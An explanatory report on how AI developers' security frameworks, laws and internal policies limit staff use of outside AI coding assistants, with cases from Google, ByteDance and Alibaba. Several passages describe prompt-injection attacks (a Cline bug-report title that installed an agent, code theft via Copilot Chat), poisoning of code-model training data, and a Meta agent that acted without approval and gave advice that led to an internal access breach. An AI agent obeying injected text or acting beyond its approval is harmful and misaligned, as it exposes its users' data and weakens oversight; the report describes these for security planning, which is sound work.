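# How AI developers' security rules limit their own staff's use of AI

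## What do AI developers keep secret, and how can an AI tool expose it?

AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are companies, or divisions of companies, that train their own frontier AI models. Competitors and foreign governments would like to have the labs' models, their methods for building them, and their unpublished research. Lab researchers also use AI tools, which have to read some of this material to help with research. So labs set rules on which models their staff may use, which vendors may supply them, and what an AI agent (a model that takes actions itself, such as editing files or running code) may open, change or connect to.

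Ordinary software firms also have security rules that limit their staff's use of AI. It is unclear whether the risks are so much greater for AI labs that they are slower to start using AI than other software firms, even though labs build it. That depends on what the labs' secrets are and how an AI tool could expose them.

### Four kinds of secret

AI developers keep model weights secret. These are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it. Developers also guard algorithmic insights, which are techniques or know-how, such as training recipes, that make models better or cheaper to build. They protect their research code and data, meaning the programs that train and test models and the datasets those programs use. They also protect unreleased results, including test scores, records of experiments that worked or failed, and the abilities of models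 used only inside the lab.

AI developers keep their models' weights secret. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* describes a model as "just a large file of numbers on a server". A lab can keep that file on a few machines, and a thief would have to move so much data that the traffic would stand out. Anthropic made use of this when it tightened its security in May 2025 and began to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights.

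*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, points out that someone could pass on a valuable insight in a short chat, a sketch or a snippet of code. A single recipe may exist as code, as internal documentation and in its developers' memories, so securing one copy does not secure the others. Even important insights can be compact. The attention mechanism behind the transformer, the design on which most large language models rest, is simple enough to explain at a party. Aschenbrenner compares labs with trading firms, where, people told him, an hour's conversation could give a competitor the firm's whole advantage.

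Stolen weights give a thief a working model at once, while a stolen insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, so a year of better methods had roughly the same effect as tripling computing power. Some insights lose their value within a few weeks, though, because someone else finds them independently.

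The RAND report draws on a literature scan and the views of 20 experts, so its ranking of dangers is informed opinion, not a count of thefts. It lists AI coding assistants as one of 44 ways to get at an insight. The experts worried most about conference chats, former employees and recruited insiders.

### What a coding assistant sends, and to whom

The simplest coding assistant completes the line under the programmer's cursor. A chat assistant answers questions about code that the programmer pastes in. An agent reads files and runs commands by itself until it finishes a task. The model behind each of these usually runs on a server, so the program on the programmer's computer has to send it text.

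Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

1. The program on the engineer's computer assembles a prompt, the text that the model will work from. It contains the engineer's request, standing instructions, a list of tools the model can call, and the path of the folder in which the engineer is working.
2. The program sends the prompt to the server. The model generates either a final answer or a tool call, for instance a command that prints the contents of a file.
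3. The program runs that command on the engineer's computer, adds the output to the prompt, and sends everything again.
4. The cycle repeats until the model generates an answer instead of a tool call.

A file can leave the computer without the engineer pasting anything in. The model's tool calls determine which files are sent, and one request can set off hundreds of these calls. Each new request also resends the conversation so far, until the program replaces a very long history with a shorter version. The server's address is a setting, so an engineer can point Codex at any server that offers the same interface, including one the lab runs.

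An outside tool is one that another company makes and usually hosts, so that server usually belongs to the vendor. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, a page of documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, the program runs locally and sends prompts and model outputs over an encrypted connection. The encryption keeps out eavesdroppers, but Anthropic still receives the text. In the web version, Anthropic copies the engineer's whole repository (the project's folder of code) to a virtual machine that it manages. Claude Code also stores a readable transcript of each session on the engineer's disk, for 30 days by default.

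A model's developer may still receive customers' data when they buy the model through a cloud company. AWS's *Data retention* rules allow customers to use certain models only after they turn on a setting that lets Amazon retain their data and share it with the developer.

### How secrets get out

Sending code to an outside AI tool already exposes it, and the risk is greater for an AI lab than for most customers. An OpenAI engineer who used Claude Code would be showing OpenAI's code to a direct competitor, while a bank would be showing its code to a supplier. A vendor that mined customers' code for research ideas would risk its contracts and reputation, so the likelier dangers are a break-in at the vendor or a curious employee. But a lab can't check from outside whether anyone has read its code, and a single reader is enough to expose an insight that fits in a few lines.

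Text can also stay with the vendor. Anthropic keeps business customers' data for 30 days as standard. Some customers can get "zero data retention", under which Anthropic does not store prompts and answers once it has returned the answer. This does not cover a developer who signs in with a personal account, and Anthropic may keep sessions flagged for misuse for up to two years, according to its *Zero Data Retention* page. For its strongest models, Anthropic's *Covered Models* policy sets a default minimum of 30 days, starting with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, so checking each exchange and then discarding it would miss the pattern. After customers objected, Anthropic offered to let them keep the stored data in their own cloud accounts, and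 gave eligible ones zero retention in the meantime. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced a way to monitor for misuse without keeping customers' prompts, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

Whether a vendor trains on the text depends mostly on the type of account. Anthropic does not train on business customers' code or prompts unless they opt in. It does train on data from personal accounts whose owners have left the training setting on, and it keeps that data for five years. In April 2026 GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary that makes the assistant Copilot, began training on individual subscribers' prompts, code snippets, file names and repository structure unless they opt out. Its business plans are exempt. Even a lab with the best available contract can therefore lose text if an employee uses a personal account.

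A lab can also put its secrets into a model by training it on the lab's codebase or on staff coding sessions. This can make a coding assistant more useful, and GitHub says that training on Microsoft employees' sessions has improved Copilot's suggestions. But the model may later reproduce what it learned. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) tested for this in four open models in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*. They gave each model the opening of a function (a self-contained piece of a program) from its training data and let it write the rest. A coding agent then ran the original and the model's version on about ten inputs and compared the results. They counted a function as memorized if the two versions behaved alike on at least 80% of the inputs, their wording differed, and a similar model that had not trained on that data failed to reproduce the behavior.

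Between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions that another model had picked out as containing logic worth protecting met that test. In a private codebase with 5,000 such functions, the same rates would mean 15 to 170. Checks that only compare wording miss more than 90% of the functions flagged by running tests, so a lab that searched a model's outputs for copied text would underestimate how much the model had memorized. However, the experiment used code from open training sets, and to ask for a secret function, an outsider would need to know roughly how it begins. The true rates could also be higher. The memorization rates in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025), which looks at models after extra training on code, are lower bounds because its extraction method does not catch every case.

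Labs also keep some projects secret from their own staff. A compartment is a group of people and systems allowed to see one secret project but not the others. An assistant that can search the entire codebase has wider access than any of its users, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that its suggestions can reveal code from a project the user isn't allowed to open. This can happen without anyone intending it.

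A related incident occurred at Meta in March 2026. Mann, in *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*, reported that an agent had acted without approval and that employees had gained unauthorized access to sensitive company and user data; Meta confirmed the incident. According to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, an engineer asked a question on an internal forum, a colleague used an agent to analyze it, and the engineer followed the agent's flawed advice. Knowles (2026), in *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak*, reports that the exposure lasted about two hours and that, according to Meta, the data did not leave the company. These accounts don't mention research secrets, but they show that an engineer removed part of an internal access barrier on an AI agent's advice.

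Agents add another way for secrets to leak, because they can act on the outside world. Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who warns against giving one system access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Such a system is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read, and the model may follow them as if they came from its user. A research agent has access to private data by design, so if it also reads web pages and can send data over the internet, an attacker could extract that data by planting instructions on a page it reads.

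Prompt injection attacks have happened outside the labs. In January 2026 someone filed a bug report with Cline, a coding assistant, whose title contained a command to install a certain package. An automated agent that sorted Cline's bug reports processed the title, and after the attacker exploited several more flaws, thousands of computers ended up with a different agent that had full system access and that their owners had never asked for. That attack did not steal code, but according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, researchers demonstrated such theft in 2025 by using prompt injection on GitHub's Copilot Chat to extract source code and passwords from private repositories.

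### The reverse flow

A rival's material can also enter a lab. If the lab's engineers write code with a rival's assistant, the assistant's outputs end up in the lab's repository and in its logs of coding sessions. If the lab then trained a model on either, it would be distilling the rival's model by accident. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs so that it picks up the other's abilities, and labs have quarreled over it. A lab that wants to be able to show that its models do not derive from a rival's has to track which tool wrote what, or keep the rival's tools away from anything it might train on.

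### A failing training script

Imagine an engineer at a lab whose training run keeps crashing. The engineer opens an outside coding agent in the project folder and types: "The loss blows up after step 41,000. Find out why." (The loss is the error that training tries to reduce.) The model's first tool call prints the training script. The next ones print the settings file and the end of the error log, then list the neighboring files to find where the script gets its data. A few minutes later the agent proposes a lower learning rate, the setting for how far each step adjusts the weights, and runs a short test. It has done its job well. By then the following has reached the vendor:

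| What leaves the building | Example | What a competitor could infer |
|---|---|---|
| Request and folder path | a folder named "long-context-v3/phase2" | the lab is working on longer inputs, in stages, and this is not its first attempt |
| Code | the script, with a custom update rule for the weights | part of the recipe, ready to copy |
| Hyperparameters (settings that engineers choose before training) | 80 layers, width 8,192, 15 trillion tokens of text | the model's size and its computing budget |
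| File names | "filter_synthetic_math", "old_router_abandoned" | what kind of data the lab makes, and an idea that did not work |
| Error log | number of machines, steps per hour, loss at each step | the size of the cluster, how well the recipe works, and when the run will end |

A competitor can estimate the scale of an unannounced model from three hyperparameters in its settings file: the number of layers, the width and the number of training tokens (words or parts of words). By a common rule of thumb, a standard transformer with L layers and width d has about 12 × L × d² weights, which here comes to about 64 billion. By another, training takes about six operations per weight per token, or about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations here.

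That model's weights, at two bytes each, would take up about 130 gigabytes. The text of the debugging session might be a few hundred kilobytes, too little to trigger a limit on outbound traffic that would catch a theft of the weights.

The engineer could have pasted only the error message into a chat window, with the numbers changed. That would have been safer but slower, and it would have lost the agent's ability to search other files, which mattered because the fault was in a file the engineer had not thought to open. Harm from using the agent is also not certain. The competitor in the table stands for anyone who gets to read the text, and with zero retention there may be no text left to read an hour later.

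A firm that makes accounting software could run the same session and lose much less, because its vendor is probably not a rival in accounting and its error logs reveal little about its strategy. But that firm would have no model of its own to use instead. The lab can connect the agent to a model it trained and runs on systems it controls. The vendor is then no longer involved, and the remaining concerns are the lab's own compartments and what the agent does.

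## What do security standards and laws ask of labs that use AI tools?

The AI laws of the European Union, California and New York set broad duties for developers, mainly to protect their models from theft and to report on how they use them. The laws do not specify which coding assistants a lab's staff may use. The most specific rules come from two voluntary frameworks, RAND's five-level security scale and a draft standard for its top level.

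### RAND's five security levels

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues introduced the scale in *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024). They sorted attackers into classes by the people, time and money each could devote to one operation, then listed the protections that would probably stop each class. In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the same attacker classes to algorithmic insights, so a lab can have one security level for its weights and another for its insights.

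| Level | Attackers it should stop | What they can spend on one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and better hackers who attack at random | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Most professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million (an insider has less money but already has access) |
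| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state support |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, with infrastructure that a state has built over decades |

RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 level 4 attacks a year. For level 5, it claims only that a system could plausibly stop most of the attacks at that level.

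The insight levels add rules about laptops, browsers, documents and people to the rules in the weight levels. From weight level 2 upward, a lab keeps its weights on servers and off laptops, which removes a class of attacks. It can't do the same with insights, because researchers need to work directly with the code and notes.

A lab might aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights if it thinks thieves want the model more than the methods used to build it. A coding assistant mostly reads code, logs and notes, so it falls largely under the rules for insights. A lab with very well guarded weights could therefore still let its staff use an outside assistant.

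In their framework, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list the measures a lab would probably need if it wanted to protect a particular insight from a particular attacker. They do not say which insights deserve the effort or rank the measures within a level, and they warn against using the lists as a compliance checklist.

### What each level means for an AI tool

Only a few of RAND's rules mention AI tools, but many others limit their use because an AI assistant is also a website, a browser extension or a program that opens files.

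At level 1, labs keep experimental models and test interfaces off the public internet or behind strong login controls. Staff who know insights sign nondisclosure agreements covering those insights. No technical rule at this level would stop an engineer from pasting code into an outside chatbot.

At Level 2, a lab should not freely use its most sensitive insights to train models that outsiders can query. Someone has to review each such use for risk, the resulting model has to stay inside the same security boundary (the set of systems the lab trusts with the secret), and the model's outputs must not make it much easier for the insight to leak. So a lab could train an in-house coding assistant on its own training code, but it could not then sell that assistant to customers. This is a sensible precaution given the memorization that Meeus and colleagues measured.

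Two other level 2 rules implicitly apply to AI tools. Engineers with access to insights may install only approved browser extensions, and some AI assistants come as extensions. Staff also may not send sensitive insights through uncontrolled channels, such as text messages, personal email and unmanaged messaging apps. A chatbot on a personal account is also an uncontrolled channel. Using an outside assistant under a company contract breaks no level 2 rule.

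Level 3 makes outside tools much harder to use casually:

- Staff who handle insights browse from a separate profile, virtual machine or device that can open only approved sites. An outside chatbot works there only if the security team has approved its address.
- Data-loss-prevention software watches the channels through which data can leave, and blocks or quarantines suspicious transfers. Other controls can stop an engineer from copying text into a program that the lab doesn't manage.
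- Labels on sensitive files can limit which programs may open them, and a coding agent is one such program.
- Security staff review each outside software package and fix its version. Developers copy unknown code only onto a machine that holds no insights. An agent that downloads a library by itself to fix a bug would break these rules unless the lab restricts it to packages that someone has already reviewed.
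- Compartments become formal, with codewords, lists of authorized people and a login system that enforces the lists. Monitoring software raises an alert when someone repeatedly copies material from several compartments into one place. An assistant that indexes the whole codebase for search would do exactly that.

A lab could meet all of these requirements and still use an outside coding assistant if it approved the vendor's address, installed the program on managed laptops and kept the assistant from accessing labeled files. Under Level 3, the security team decides whether to allow this.

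At level 4 the lab loses that choice. Developers who handle sensitive insights have to give up "external cloud AI-coding assistants that require communication with third-party vendors". The rule depends on whether the tool communicates with a vendor, so a promise from the vendor to delete everything at once does not help. It applies to people who work with sensitive insights, so the team that maintains the lab's public website could keep its assistant. It also leaves room for an in-house model, and for another company's open-weight model that the lab installs on its own machines. (In the summary table RAND's researchers shorten the rule to a ban on "nonlocal" assistants, which might suggest that the model has to run on the engineer's own computer. The full text concerns only outside vendors.)

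Other level 4 measures have a similar effect. Production systems that run the most sensitive workloads have no connection to the internet, so a vendor's server could not reach them. The operating system tags every file derived from a sensitive one and blocks copies to unauthorized places unless someone logs an exemption. If a coding agent reads a tagged file and saves a transcript, the transcript should get the tag too.

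At level 5, staff handle the most sensitive insights only in isolated buildings, and the top compartments share no network. An AI assistant would have to run inside the building, with a separate copy for each of those compartments.

### The evidence behind the level 4 rule

RAND cites two demonstrations as evidence that coding assistants leak secrets. The first, from 2025, used prompt injection to steal code through GitHub's Copilot Chat. In the second, from 2021, researchers planted files in the training data of code-completion models and got them to suggest insecure code. In both cases an outsider manipulated the assistant. Neither involved a vendor's employee reading a customer's code or a thief breaking into the vendor. An assistant that the lab hosts itself can be vulnerable to the same attacks, although an isolated network would prevent it from sending secrets out. The case for the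 ban rests on an older worry about any supplier with access to secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include cloud providers, chat services and code-hosting sites among these suppliers, and point to a breach of the US government's personnel office that began with credentials stolen from a subcontractor.

The levels rest on expert judgment. RAND held a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, with ten participants attending in person and ten contributing separately. It also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. The experts gave yes-or-no ratings of whether each class of attacker could carry out an attack and whether defenses would work. RAND combined the answers into five-point scores and looked for levels where the defense seemed too weak or too strong for the attacker. It later took comments from the participants and from people at the Frontier Model Forum, an industry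 body.

Four of the participants were security engineers, four were security leaders, three knew about spying through human sources and three about hardware security. One is listed under AI research and one under AI safety. The group could say much more about how thieves work than about what a researcher loses without a coding tool, and RAND did not measure that loss. The experts disagreed over whether the strictest measures are worth the lost productivity, but they agreed far more about levels 1 and 2.

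The workshop also took place 14 months before the report came out. RAND lists the danger under "Autocomplete and code assistant leakage", which fits a tool that suggests code better than one that runs commands for hours. A separate entry covers prompt injection against models that can execute code. The rules for each level do not cover what an agent may do on its own.

### A draft standard for level 5

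The SL5 Task Force, a project of the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, wants to make level 5 possible for US labs before they need it, so that a lab could put it in place within months of deciding to. Thiergart (2025), in the May 2025 talk *Security*, described a group of about 40 people who hoped to do this within three years. By March 2026 the task force had about 100 people on its technical side alone and had published version 0.1 of its standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The standard's acknowledgments include OpenAI's chief information security officer and a deputy chief at Anthropic, though being listed does not mean endorsement.

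The draft standard is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalog of security controls. The catalog's numbered controls have blanks for each organization to fill in. An overlay fills in those blanks and adds guidance without replacing the original text. For example, one control requires organizations to block all software except programs on an approved list. The overlay applies this control to the machines that hold the weights of the most dangerous models, and also bars anyone from using an interactive coding environment on them. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

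Thiergart and colleagues propose a design for a lab that is close to automating AI research and must keep its secrets in while AI does much of the work. Staff and AI models write code and run experiments on a network with no connection to the outside world. Inside that network are "weight enclaves", the machines that train and run the protected models. Code enters an enclave only after someone has tested it and signed it cryptographically. Experiments that AI models write and run stay outside the enclaves, on confined machines with few privileges.

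A coding assistant that runs on a vendor's servers cannot work in the enclave because the wider network is cut off, so the standard does not need a separate rule against it. An in-house model can still be useful there, even though a physical limit restricts how much data can leave, because text takes up much less space than model weights. If the limit were one gigabyte a day, the enclave could send out some 250 million tokens of answers and code a day, at about four bytes per token, while smuggling out the 130-gigabyte model from the debugging example would take 130 days.

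Incoming data is harder to handle. All outside data goes first to a separate staging area, where software screens it for attacks on AI models and people review whatever the software flags. This covers prompts, code, configuration files and images as well as training data, so a research agent could not open a web page or fetch a library directly. Thiergart and colleagues admit that no current detector can reliably stop a skilled attacker, and list this among their open questions.

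The standard also has labs assign every job one of five sensitivity levels, based on how close it comes to protected models and critical systems. Level 1 covers ordinary corporate access, and level 5 covers custodians of the weights. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modeled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. From level 4 up, the lab also interviews the employee and their references. It repeats the screening every 18 months at level 1 and every 13 months at level 5. Only people at level 5 may enter the secure areas without an escort, and they must go in pairs.

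RAND's framework includes labels for the material itself. At insight level 3, a lab marks documents with grades such as "internal", "restricted" and "highly restricted", which help determine where a document may be stored and who may open it. A lab that wanted to control AI tools in detail would need both schemes, because whether an agent may read a file should depend on the file and on the person who started the agent.

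### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect those models with adequate cybersecurity. A developer can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. In the code's safety and security chapter, signatories commit to name the kinds of attackers they defend against, including insiders, and to protect the weights of unreleased models. To protect those weights, a lab has to control which programs, including AI agents, can reach them. The chapter does not specify which AI assistant a lab's engineers may use.

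*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points to a measure in the code that requires a report on each model to describe how the developer has used it and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. A signatory therefore has to tell regulators when its staff use a model for research, but the measure does not limit that use.

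California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers internal use of their models and describes how they secure unreleased weights. They must also assess the risk of catastrophe from internal use and send the state a summary every quarter. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

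SB 53 addresses catastrophic risks from a developer's own models, such as a model escaping its developer's oversight. Its rules on internal use would not cover an engineer at a lab who showed a rival's agent the lab's entire training code, even though that could be a commercial disaster.

Charnock and colleagues group New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, with SB 53 and the EU code as rules that make developers report to regulators about internal AI use. They find that neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies what such a report should contain. They propose that it cover which uses the lab prohibits, who has access, what rules staff must follow, how long models work without a human steering them, and what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. An account of where models fit into the training pipeline can give competitors ideas, so they suggest short public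 summaries, with the details going to regulators or to auditors bound by confidentiality agreements.

Trade-secret law bears most directly on the use of coding assistants. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, information counts as a trade secret only if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not know it. EU law has a similar test. A firm that fails the test isn't fined, but it can't sue under trade-secret law when someone takes the information.

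The statute does not list the measures a firm must take to protect its trade secrets, so a court looks at the circumstances. Sharing code with a supplier under a confidentiality agreement is ordinary business and should not by itself destroy protection. If an employee pastes the same code into a personal account, on terms that let the vendor train on it, a defendant could argue that the firm failed to protect its secret, particularly if the firm knew this was happening and did nothing. A firm therefore has a legal reason to write down which AI tools are allowed and to enforce the policy. This applies to an accounting software company as much as to an AI lab, though a court may expect more care from a firm whose secrets are worth billions.

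A firm can also fail to protect a secret because it did not realize it had one. *Proprietary AI data labels are often unprotected trade secrets* (Robertson, 2026) reports that the lawyer Matthew Kohel considers the custom tools companies use to filter and manage AI data an overlooked example. In the debugging session described earlier, one of the file names that reached the vendor was "filter_synthetic_math".

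### What labs have promised, and the level they have reached

Since a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve AI companies have published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Typically, when a model reaches a threshold of dangerous ability, the company adds protections, which can include better security against theft. Some companies describe that security in terms close to RAND's. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework recommends a RAND level for each threshold. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it aimed to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and ordinary insiders from stealing weights, but not sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target the company. That is roughly RAND's weight level 3 with part of the insider threat removed. These commitments concern stolen weights and do not settle which AI tools staff may use.

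The promises are often loose. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The median was 21% on the part that includes security. Many companies write that they "may consider" a step or will act "as appropriate", and some have weakened commitments in later versions without a clear explanation. The scores cover only the documents, so a lab with strong security but a vague framework would score badly.

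Estimates of the labs' real level are vaguer than the scale they use:

| Date | Source | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Undated, probably late 2025 | SL5 Task Force | Best practice at labs falls short of level 5, and will probably still do so when AI can automate AI research |
| July 2026 | Brass-Gershovich and colleagues | Most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower insight levels |

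The first comes from *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a web page by the SL5 Task Force. The page has a count of about 50 participants, which dates it to between the May 2025 talk and the March 2026 draft standard. It rules out only the top level. The draft standard aims for level 5 in 2028 or 2029, but Thiergart and colleagues point out that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028.

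The RAND estimate is more useful for AI tools, but also more hedged. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat levels 1 and 2 as good practice that most labs could adopt quickly, and say labs could probably begin level 3 now. In a made-up case that follows one secret training recipe through the levels, they label level 1 "Current Best Practice". That lab has secure logins and encrypted company messaging, but any employee who logs in can read any team's insights. On that evidence, the typical lab is at about level 1 or 2 for insights, with some level 3 measures. The estimate comes from informed outsiders, and no audit of a named lab against the insight levels supports it.

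Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring and securing its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. This result doesn't correspond to a RAND security level, but it suggests that a company's actual security can differ from its written policies, even at the company with the highest-scoring framework.

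Labs may not improve their security much further without outside help. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 report, accepts that AI companies have strong reasons to protect their intellectual property, but argues that market forces alone will not solve the problem and makes the case for a national program.

If the RAND estimate is right, most labs are still two or three levels below level 4, which rules out vendor-hosted coding assistants. A lab that already forbids its researchers to use a rival's assistant has adopted a level 4 rule early. It may have a good reason to, because Nevo and colleagues classed attackers by what they can spend, which leaves out a vendor that is also a rival.

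## Which outside AI tools may lab staff use?

Google, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, ByteDance and Alibaba have all restricted their staff's use of outside AI tools at some point since 2025. All six train their own models, but most of their engineers work on products such as search, shopping, office software or video apps, and know little about how their company trains AI. Much less is public about the rules on outside tools at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, whose main business is AI.

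The companies have said little publicly about these rules. Most of the evidence comes from leaked documents and unnamed employees, and its quality varies by case.

| Company | Date | What the company restricted | Reported exceptions | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Reported April 2026, looser by September 2026 | Claude Code and Codex, for most staff | Staff with a business case, some DeepMind teams | Unnamed former employees; a spokesperson confirmed the later access |
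| Meta | June 2026 | Some uses of Claude Code and Codex in its applied AI engineering division | Other coding work | Internal documents that reporters saw |
| Amazon | Reported February 2026, lifted by May 2026 | Outside coding tools on production code | Teams with formal approval | Press accounts of internal guidance and forum posts |
| Microsoft | May 2026 | Claude Code licenses, mainly in the division behind Windows and Microsoft 365 | None known | A division head's explanation and unnamed sources |
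| Microsoft | June 2026 | Claude Fable 5, for its own staff | Other Claude models | Press reports |
| Alibaba | July 2026 | Claude Code at work | None known | One person who knew of the order |
| ByteDance | November 2026 | Outside AI access to code and documents with the internal grade L4 | Some work by its AI team | A leaked notice and a manager's replies to staff |

### Six reasons to restrict a tool

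Companies usually give one reason for a restriction, and their employees often suspect another. The details of a rule offer a way to check, because each reason would lead to a different kind of rule:

- A company worried about its code leaking to the vendor would restrict tools according to what they can read. It would relax the rule for public material, or for a vendor that keeps nothing.
- A company worried about a rival's outputs contaminating its training data would restrict where those outputs go. Its engineers could show the tool almost anything.
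- A company worried about contract terms that forbid customers to build competing models would restrict what its engineers build with the tool.
- A company that wanted to promote its own product would restrict competitors' tools everywhere, even on trivial code.
- A company that wanted to save money would set quotas or cancel licenses, and would care little about which files a tool reads.
- A company that distrusted a vendor's country would ban that country's tools whatever terms the vendor offered.

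This test is rough because one rule can serve several purposes, and a company may choose a broad rule when a precise one would be hard to enforce.

### Google

Google had barred most of its employees from using Claude Code and Codex because of security concerns, according to Bloomberg's *Google Internal Politics Leave It Playing Catch-Up on AI Coding* (2026). Staff could ask for an exception if they had a business case. Some teams at Google DeepMind used Claude Code, including people who worked on the Gemini model. A long extract on the technology forum Slashdot shows that one former employee described the ban and the exceptions, while three described the use at DeepMind, so the evidence for that use is stronger.

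Secrecy alone doesn't explain this pattern. The Gemini team knows the training methods a rival would most want, so a company that mainly feared losing AI secrets would have kept the tool from that team first, as RAND's level 4 rule does. Google apparently did the opposite. One former employee said this was because Google wants "the best people to use the best tool". Google may also have limited what Claude Code could read on those teams.

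Another plausible motive for the ban is promoting Google's own products. Bloomberg's sources linked the ban to the company's emphasis on its own technology, and a Google spokesperson responded to the report by praising the adoption of internal tools, according to Business Today (2026).

By September 2026 Google had loosened the rule, giving more engineers access to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 through Antigravity, Google's own development platform (Abdullahi, 2026, *Google Lets Engineers Use Claude for Coding as Gemini Remains the Default*). A spokesperson confirmed that engineers can use selected outside models alongside Gemini for specialized work. Google sets quotas on Claude and keeps Gemini as the default.

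This suggests that Google's security concern was partly about Anthropic's program and less about its model. Anthropic makes Claude Code, whereas Google controls Antigravity and can decide which files it sends and what it records. The quotas do little to protect secrets, since an engineer could reveal a valuable insight in a single request. They make more sense as a way to limit costs or keep engineers on Gemini.

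### ByteDance and Alibaba

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has the rule that depends most closely on how secret the material is. In November 2026 it reportedly began to block outside AI tools from all code repositories and office documents graded L4, even if employees pay for the tools themselves. A person familiar with the matter told reporters that staff may still use personal accounts for public work information and in their private lives, according to *字节跳动限制外部AI工具访问内部资料* (2026) on the Chinese business site 每经网.

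Wu (2026), in *ByteDance reportedly tightens access to Claude and Codex*, takes L4 to be a job grade that covers team leads. This is probably a mistake, because Hong Dingkun, ByteDance's vice president of technology, defended the rule by warning that a leak of content at L3 or above would have very serious consequences. The grades therefore seem to apply to files, like the labels in RAND's framework, but they are unrelated to RAND's security levels.

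Some employees asked whether ByteDance was pushing them toward its own tools. Hong denied it, saying that companies don't need to promote a product by banning the alternatives, because forcing people to use something works badly. But a manager would probably have denied it in any case. ByteDance had also reportedly told staff in May 2025 that it would phase out the coding tools Cursor and Windsurf because of leaks, and offered its own assistant, Trae, as the replacement.

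Still, the details of the November rule support Hong. The reported block covers only L4 material, and a company that mainly wanted to promote Trae would have no reason to stop there. The lack of an L3 block fits less well, because ByteDance should have blocked those files too if a leak of them would be so serious. Wu reports that the company is introducing the rule in phases, so it may block them later.

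ByteDance also exempted some work by Seed, the team that builds its AI models. As at Google, the people with the most valuable AI secrets seem to have more freedom than their colleagues. But model developers also have a special need for outside models, because they have to compare them with their own.

The evidence for this is thinner than it looks from the number of articles. *消息称字节将大面积限制员工使用Claude、Codex等外部AI工具* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, traces the story to an account that publishes leaks from large technology companies. Later reports mostly repeat the same notice and the same two remarks by Hong. The person who explained the exception for personal use adds some support, because that explanation assumes the rule exists.

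ByteDance has a separate ban on distillation. In 2023, its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly forbade researchers to train models on rivals' outputs, according to *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026). He accepted that ByteDance might fall behind as a result, and models from several smaller Chinese companies have since overtaken its own.

Alibaba's ban is broader and harder to explain by a single motive. In July 2026 it told employees to stop using Claude Code at work and to use its own platform, Qoder, according to one person familiar with the order, whom Reuters quotes in AsiaOne's *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source says* (2026). Two disputes came just before it:

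- In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign it had yet seen against Claude.
- A few days before the ban, developers found that Claude Code checked a computer's time zone and proxy settings and added subtle markers to the prompts it sent to Anthropic. These could help Anthropic identify users with links to China. An Anthropic employee called this an experiment, launched in March, to stop unauthorized resellers and distillation.

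The markers gave Alibaba a security reason as well as a political one. Claude Code runs on the engineer's own computer with access to the engineer's files, and its vendor had added a function that users did not know about. But Alibaba would also gain if more of its staff used Qoder, and it might simply have been retaliating. The timing suggests that the markers were the trigger, but one unnamed source isn't enough to establish which of these motives mattered.

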